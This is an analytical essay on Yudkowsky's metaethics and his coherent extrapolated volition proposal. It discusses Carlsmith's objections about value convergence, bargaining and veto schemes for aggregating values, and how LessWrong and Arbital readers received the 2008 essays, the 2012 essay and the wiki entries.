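In a 2024 essay on AI and human values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked why Yudkowsky should expect people's values to agree on reflection. Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile, meaning that a powerful agent with slightly wrong values would create a nearly worthless future. If it cared about everything people care about except avoiding boredom, it might repeat one perfect experience forever. The usual explanation is that two sets of values can agree in familiar cases but favor different outcomes when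 an agent searches a vast range of possibilities for the best one.

Carlsmith points out that this explanation applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience, or with living happily in a simulation. If they still thought so after reflection, they would be something like paperclip maximizers from Yudkowsky's point of view. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering. They often have similar backgrounds and ways of thinking, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, and two complete egoists would want different futures even if they reasoned identically.

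Carlsmith calls the claim that people would converge on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He also finds it hard to square with Yudkowsky's argument that the world corrects an agent's false beliefs but not its values, so an AI that reflects on its values could settle on any of a great many consistent results. Carlsmith asks why the same wouldn't happen to humans, who are also reconciling conflicting impulses from different starting points.

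Taken to the extreme, this reasoning would lead a person to trust only his present self, since reading a book might change his values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't endorse that conclusion. He thinks many people would make a far better future than a paperclip maximizer would, and that Yudkowsky's assumptions about fragility are open to question. But anyone who keeps those assumptions needs some evidence that the differences between people's values are small enough.

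*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* takes a more hopeful view. The best possible world for a Catholic is very different from the best one for someone who cares only about pleasure, but their extrapolated wishes might still agree, because each would first learn whether their present doctrine was true. The essay predicts a lot of convergence on whether slavery is bad, and less on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. It doesn't demonstrate this, but the prediction is compatible with most of what Carlsmith says, because Alice and Bob could agree about nearly every act they will ever have to judge and still want to do incompatible things with a galaxy.

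### One person's volition and everyone's

Arbital separates two ideas that are easy to confuse. Extrapolated volition, or EV, is the theory of what one person means by "right". Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the proposal for what an AI should do on behalf of everyone now alive. (Yudkowsky thinks CEV is much too difficult for the first very advanced AI that anyone builds.)

Wei Dai said in 2011 that an AI following CEV would do what is "right" according to Yudkowsky's theory, but what CEV recommends can differ from what a given person means by "right". Suppose Alice's extrapolated self cares very strongly about sparing cows, and Bob's would mildly prefer to go on eating beef. Under CEV, a few people with strong preferences can outweigh many with weak ones, and Yudkowsky uses the protection of animals as his example. The AI might therefore protect cows even if most people were like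 Bob. This would be a settlement between people with different standards, and it wouldn't make eating cows wrong in Bob's sense of the word.

The 2004 paper had already rejected majority voting. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. He also wanted the AI to require more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent one. The AI was to work out what people would wish for if they "had grown up farther together", including how they would influence one another. The wiki's summary leaves this out, listing only the improvements to knowledge, thinking and self-control. The omission is significant because people who grew up together might come to agree where people extrapolated separately would not.

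CEV also needs a justification that EV doesn't provide. As one commenter noted in 2013, nobody can prefer humanity's extrapolated volition to their own, because their own already includes any concern they have for other people. If Alice's extrapolated self would want Bob to have a say, her own volition will give him one. She would need a further reason to accept a procedure that gives him a say whether or not her extrapolated self would want that.

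### Agreeing before anyone knows the result

Yudkowsky's main moral argument for having the AI consider everyone's wishes is that this would be the least "jerky" thing to do. A person who had the AI follow only his own wishes would be a jerk to everyone else. This argument will persuade people who care about being fair, but it gives a thoroughly selfish person no reason to agree.

He also has a political answer, which is that people who disagree about what is right might agree on a procedure for finding out, especially while nobody knows the result. He illustrates this with two imaginary scientists. Millikan thinks that an electron weighs 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan thinks it weighs a million times less. Neither wants to program an AI with the other's figure, and both would hate a compromise halfway between the two exponents. But they could agree to give the AI good rules of evidence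 and let it work out the mass.

The comparison is imperfect, because there is one electron mass for the scientists to discover, while Alice and Bob may have two different standards. Yudkowsky concedes this and argues from bargaining instead. If Alice asks Carol, Dennis and Evelyn to have the AI follow her extrapolated volition and not Bob's, they have no reason to agree unless they think hers is closer to theirs. Extrapolating everyone's volition is the obvious compromise, or what game theorists call a Schelling point, an option people can settle on because it stands out.

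A commenter doubted that giving every living person equal weight stands out enough from the alternatives. People could also include animals, the dead or future generations, or give more weight to those who already have more power. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the commenter argued, the last option makes more sense, since equal weights would take influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose support the project needs. Yudkowsky replied that the living are easy to identify and can object if someone leaves them out, whereas the dead can't. He would also include small children and uncontacted tribes, partly because ignoring powerless people who are still alive seems much worse than ignoring the dead, which again appeals to decency rather than bargaining power.

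The agreement could also break down once somebody sees the result. If the ancient Greeks had built such an AI, they might have seen a future without glorious deaths in battle and cancelled it, imposing their own values. But if they had never looked, they might have missed a technical mistake that destroyed them. Yudkowsky suggests letting one person look and answer only "proceed" or "stop".

### When most people want something terrible

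Yudkowsky considers an even harder case, in which 90% of people turn out to be selfish however carefully anyone extrapolates their values, and would happily create artificial people and enslave them. The AI's builders are in the other 10%, and would still be appalled by this after reflection.

His tentative solution is to extrapolate the project's contributors separately and give them a veto. If they reject what everyone would choose, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would lead them to ignore everyone else if they had the power to. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down. In 2004 Yudkowsky had written that programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. The veto gives the contributors more power than an equal vote would, though they can only accept or refuse.

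The case also shows that Yudkowsky judges what humanity would agree on by the contributors' own standards. He says that an outcome chosen by the selfish majority would not be "righter" from the contributors' point of view. If "right" meant whatever humanity's extrapolated volition favours, the contributors could have no moral objection to that outcome.

In 2023 he added a note accepting a criticism by Thomas Cederborg. The entry had mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which ethical theories bargain with each other like delegates in a parliament. In Bostrom's original version, if the delegates fail to agree, a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator. Cederborg pointed out that this rule gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants to hurt others.

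Yudkowsky gives an example in which 1% of people want to create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If Heaven is worth +1 to an ordinary person, Hell is worth −100. Suppose that all the other 99% would choose Heaven. Without an agreement, an ordinary person can then expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than getting nothing. So the 1% can demand the entire future in exchange for not hurting anyone, and everyone else does better by accepting. If the bargaining started from an AI that did nothing, which would be worth 0 to everybody, the 1% could not make this threat.

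Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the random dictator as a starting point. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that ordinary humans probably shouldn't have tried it anyway. The criticism doesn't affect his account of what one person means by "right". But somebody has to choose where the bargaining starts, and Alice and Bob may judge that choice by different standards too.

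## Did the restatements make the view easier to understand?

Yudkowsky didn't expect his 2012 essay *By Which It May Be Judged* to convince everybody. In it he says he knows of no exposition "that works reliably" for showing that physics and logic leave enough room for morality. He had practical reasons to keep trying. People who think reductionism means lying to their children about justice won't care much for the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. Others may build AI carelessly because they trust a morality nobody can explain. He quotes a Facebook conversation with a well-known early transhumanist, who told him that only a zombie, a being without conscious experience, wouldn't value Heaven over Hell.

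His remark is about persuading people as well as being clear, and someone can fully understand the view and still reject it. The best test of clarity would be to give each version to new readers and see whether they could work out what Yudkowsky would say about the killing pill. The evidence here is weaker because it consists of comments people chose to write, mostly on LessWrong.

### What readers made of the 2012 essay

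The essay's 941 comments show that it interested people, but the count doesn't measure how many of them were confused. Many of the early comments are about other subjects, such as how to spell "God" and which old Japanese comics to read.

Some readers wrote summaries and asked whether they were fair. One proposed that "morality" refers to whatever people care about, so there is no further question of why they should care about it. This gets the pill wrong, because a man who has taken it cares about killing, and the summary would make killing moral for him. Another reader replied that the summary left open who "we" are. This reader could imagine humans whose moral intuitions differed too much to have any coherent extrapolated volition, and worried that actual humans might already be like this.

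Another reader's summary compared two designs for an AI. One has fixed values from the moment it is switched on, either as an explicit function or as all the information it needs to simulate a person who will eventually provide one. The other finds a nearby human, scans their brain and tries to extract values from it. The reader took Yudkowsky to mean that people are more like the first AI, so it doesn't matter that the universe contains no stone tablet for them to consult. This summary is much closer to Yudkowsky's view, and it anticipates the definition he later gave on Arbital, which also starts from a mind at one moment. The reader objected that small children are more like the second AI, since nobody is born with William Frankena's list of good things.

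Yudkowsky got a new way to explain Clippy from the discussion, using the example of a person whose brain has been reprogrammed to want only paperclips. This person would still think that fish tastes more like steak than like chocolate, but would eat only to stay alive and make paperclips. They would have taste but not "tastiness". Yudkowsky thought the example might help people see how Clippy can understand their pain and not care, and said he might try it in his Facebook conversation. A reader doubted that it would work on anyone who had never noticed that chocolate tastes good because of how their own brain responds to it.

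Another reader asked whether the essay could help someone whose two moral theories gave opposite answers. With a fixed budget, a charity could save four children today, or save one and pay for that child's education. Thirty years later, the educated child would support a family and have money left over to help others, while the four would have become sixteen people who needed saving. Someone answered that both sides wanted to save as many lives as possible over time and disagreed only about which policy would do it, so these weren't rival moral axioms. This answer resolves the case by using the essay's distinction between getting the facts wrong and meaning a different function.

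The essay depends on earlier ones, though. One reader thought they could follow it only because they had already understood the 2008 series. Another couldn't see how reality could be physics plus logic and asked for a link to the article that explained it.

A third reader called it a great post, agreed with its analysis of moral language, and concluded that objective moral values obviously don't exist. Yudkowsky had written in the same essay that his view was not anti-realist. This reader seems to have understood what Yudkowsky thinks "right" means but disagreed about whether to call the view anti-realist. People also argued about what his slogan "logic all the way down" meant under Pigliucci's post, and one of Yudkowsky's defenders came back to LessWrong and suggested that he confirm what he had meant.

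### The 2013 discussion

ChrisHallquist had found the 2008 series easy and asked why other people hadn't understood it. He suggested that it was easier for him because he had already read *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky's story about humans who meet aliens with very different values, and because he had a background in academic philosophy and so had thought of rigid designation independently. Luke Muehlhauser, however, suspected that Yudkowsky's vocabulary confused him because he had learnt professional philosophers' vocabulary first.

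Muehlhauser's response is the most useful evidence, because he was still confused after reading both the 2008 series and the 2012 essay. But his confusion had narrowed. In 2011 he had asked other people what the theory was, but by 2013 he could name the step he thought was missing, an argument that people's values would converge.

Ishaan, who wrote the highest-rated answer in the thread, thought Yudkowsky confused people by claiming both that morality isn't arbitrary and that no moral argument would persuade every mind. Ishaan attributed the confusion to Yudkowsky and his readers using "good" differently. Many readers use it for whatever an agent thinks everyone ought to do, so they would say that the pebblesorters think prime heaps are good. Yudkowsky would say that the pebblesorters don't care about good at all.

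Rob Bensinger, who also posted as RobbBB, compared ethics to ice cream. He argued that his preference for vanilla over chocolate isn't arbitrary, because he really has it and can't choose to drop it, even though no argument could make every possible mind share it. He found this so obvious that he didn't see where the confusion was. But readers who already suspect Yudkowsky of reducing morality to taste will probably take the comparison as an admission that he does.

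Even someone who understood the view could, when trying to be brief, state the misreading that Yudkowsky had spent years trying to prevent. The user gjm wrote that to many people the view sounds like relativism "plus terminological games", and summarized Yudkowsky as defining "good" by what human beings in fact value. Another user, nshepperd, corrected this by supposing that humans value cake. If "good" is a name for cake, then cake is still good when people stop valuing it. gjm agreed at once and called the original wording "downright misleading", blaming it on having typed a short comment on a tablet.

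Jack called nshepperd's explanation excellent but complained that people insisted on calling the view moral realism. As far as he could tell, nearly everyone on the site had the same picture of what happens when humans talk about ethics, and he thought those who used the label were playing word games to avoid admitting that they were subjectivists. Douglas_Knight answered that Yudkowsky himself avoided the word "realism" and would accept both "realist" and "cognitivist anti-realist" if asked. He thought Yudkowsky was right to do so. TheAncientGeek, who couldn't find a single coherent theory in the essays, said that a summary in standard philosophical terms would help.

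The user buybuydandavis had a different difficulty. He couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky's abstract computation implemented his own values, someone else's or a mixture of everybody's. He guessed that Yudkowsky had left this vague on purpose, since it would have been easy to clear up.

Some of the criticism had little to do with clarity. One critic complained that the series was long and rambling, but also about premises they didn't share. ChrisHallquist agreed with the first complaint and asked which premises the critic meant. The critic pointed to *The Moral Void*, a 2008 essay with a question about killing babies. They had apparently given an unexpected answer to that question, and a shorter text wouldn't have changed it.

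Most people in this thread were discussing the 2008 essays, so the thread provides little evidence of how much the 2012 essay helped. It provides better evidence of what people found difficult, mainly whose values the function depends on and whether the result counts as realism.

### Different explanations for different people

By the time he wrote for Arbital, Yudkowsky seems to have stopped looking for one explanation that would work for everyone. He notes that people approach the question of what a superintelligence should do from different angles, and that the site would eventually need a questionnaire to send each of them to the right place.

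One imagined reader thinks that talk of "should" just hides the fact that whoever builds the machine will get what they want. Yudkowsky asks this reader to consider a programmer who is trying not to be a jerk, and points out that declaring yourself God-Emperor of Earth would be a failure. Another reader says that humans are too confused about what is right and should let the machine find out. Yudkowsky asks what "right" could mean to someone who knew nothing about it, repeating his argument from *Could Anything Be Right?*. He gives other readers his examples about the ancient Greeks or liberal democratic values. He reports that, according to supporters of CEV, all these conversations lead to CEV.

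One reader of his entry on rescuing the utility function wrote that they didn't think they had seen "a clearer description" of his metaethics or of the assumptions behind CEV. Another comment called the entry a candidate for the best thing he had written in a year. Others wanted changes. One thought newcomers wouldn't understand a remark about turning the universe into paperclips, and another had started to lose track by the end of a long paragraph. One reader disputed the heat example, arguing that heat as people feel it is basic and that disordered kinetic energy is only a model of it. The reader who thought that nothing is good apart from somebody's goals remained unconvinced by the parent entry.

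These few comments came from people who had sought out a specialist wiki, some of whom were helping to edit it. They show that the entries helped some readers, but not that most readers would understand the view more easily from the entries than from the essays.

### Has Yudkowsky abandoned CEV?

A recent exchange on LessWrong shows that summaries of Yudkowsky's work can also mislead people. One participant, citing LessWrong's own wiki, wrote that the creator of CEV had disavowed it almost immediately. Another replied that Yudkowsky had not, and that plenty of people would happily defend CEV as useful to think about.

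LessWrong has two wiki entries on CEV. In the longer one, which comes from Arbital, Yudkowsky defends CEV and warns against trying it with the first AI anyone builds. According to the shorter one, he considered CEV obsolete almost as soon as he had published it in 2004, and had mixed up CEV as a first step for an AI with CEV as "a Nice Place to Live".

Someone then looked up the passage behind that phrase, in which Yudkowsky says that CEV is meant to find out what solution people want, not to be the solution. Once an AI has approximated humanity's volition, that volition can design whatever should come next, such as a constitution or another superintelligence. He adds that he tries not to treat CEV as a picture of the actual future, even though it seems like a nice place to live. Yudkowsky draws a distinction here but doesn't admit to having confused anything, and the person who found the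 passage couldn't tell where the wiki's claim had come from. The participant who started the argument withdrew the word "disavowed" but still thought that CEV has a basic flaw, because extrapolating people in different directions would give different answers.

The evidence in the exchange favours those who said he still supports CEV as a long-term aim, but he could give it up without changing his theory of what "right" means.

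### Comparing the texts themselves

Since readers' reactions settle so little, it makes sense to compare the texts directly.

| | 2008 essays | 2012 essay | Arbital entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of "right" | A fixed computation, explained by examples | A logical function, spelled out only for sharing a pie | Stated in one sentence, with three directions of extrapolation |
| Place among known theories | Hardly discussed | Not anti-realist, and not "rigid designation" | Five labels and three groups of earlier theories |
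| Objections answered | Moore; "right is whatever I want" | Moore; *Euthyphro*; arbitrariness | Moore; irreducible tags; universal persuasion |
| Main thing left unclear | Whose values count | How to get from present opinions to the function | Which changes of mind count |

The biggest improvement is in the definition. Commenters asked Yudkowsky in 2008 for a short statement that critics could test, and he gives one on Arbital. It isn't easy to read, because the sentence runs to nearly ninety words and includes the phrase "analytically identical". It also says "we" and "our" throughout, so someone who stops there will have the same question as buybuydandavis. Yudkowsky answers it only much later, in a section on academic metaethics, where he says that "right" is fixed "for each person at a single moment in time". Putting that phrase at the top would have saved readers a lot of trouble.

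The entry also contains the summary in standard terms that TheAncientGeek had wanted. In 2012 a commenter had to supply the comparison with Frank Jackson, but here Yudkowsky makes it himself. A philosopher can look up Jackson or Railton and find objections that also apply to Yudkowsky's view. But the same philosopher will misread some of Yudkowsky's labels, especially "externalist", which he uses in his own sense. Yudkowsky also says that he has rescued moral realism, so Jack would have the same complaint as before.

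Yudkowsky's answers to objections are spread across the texts. The Arbital entry answers Moore most clearly, because Yudkowsky states Moore's argument in full before replying. It also best explains why he gives up universal persuasion. But the 2012 essay is better on why people disagree, since it gives a short list of three causes, with an example for almost every case. Yudkowsky treats Wei Dai's objection in *Morality Isn’t Logical*, that the order of arguments can change a person's conclusions, mainly as a problem for designing an AI.

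In 2008, readers had to work out from the pill example which brain sets the standard, but on Arbital Yudkowsky tells them. Having a definition to check also makes other gaps easier to see. For example, he introduces his directions of extrapolation with "such as" and later calls the three he lists the "core" ones, so there may be more.

A newcomer would probably do best to start with the pie example in the 2012 essay and then read the Arbital entry, beginning with its section on academic metaethics. The 2008 essays are still worth reading for the reasons that led Yudkowsky to the view, but they are a poor place to learn what the view is.
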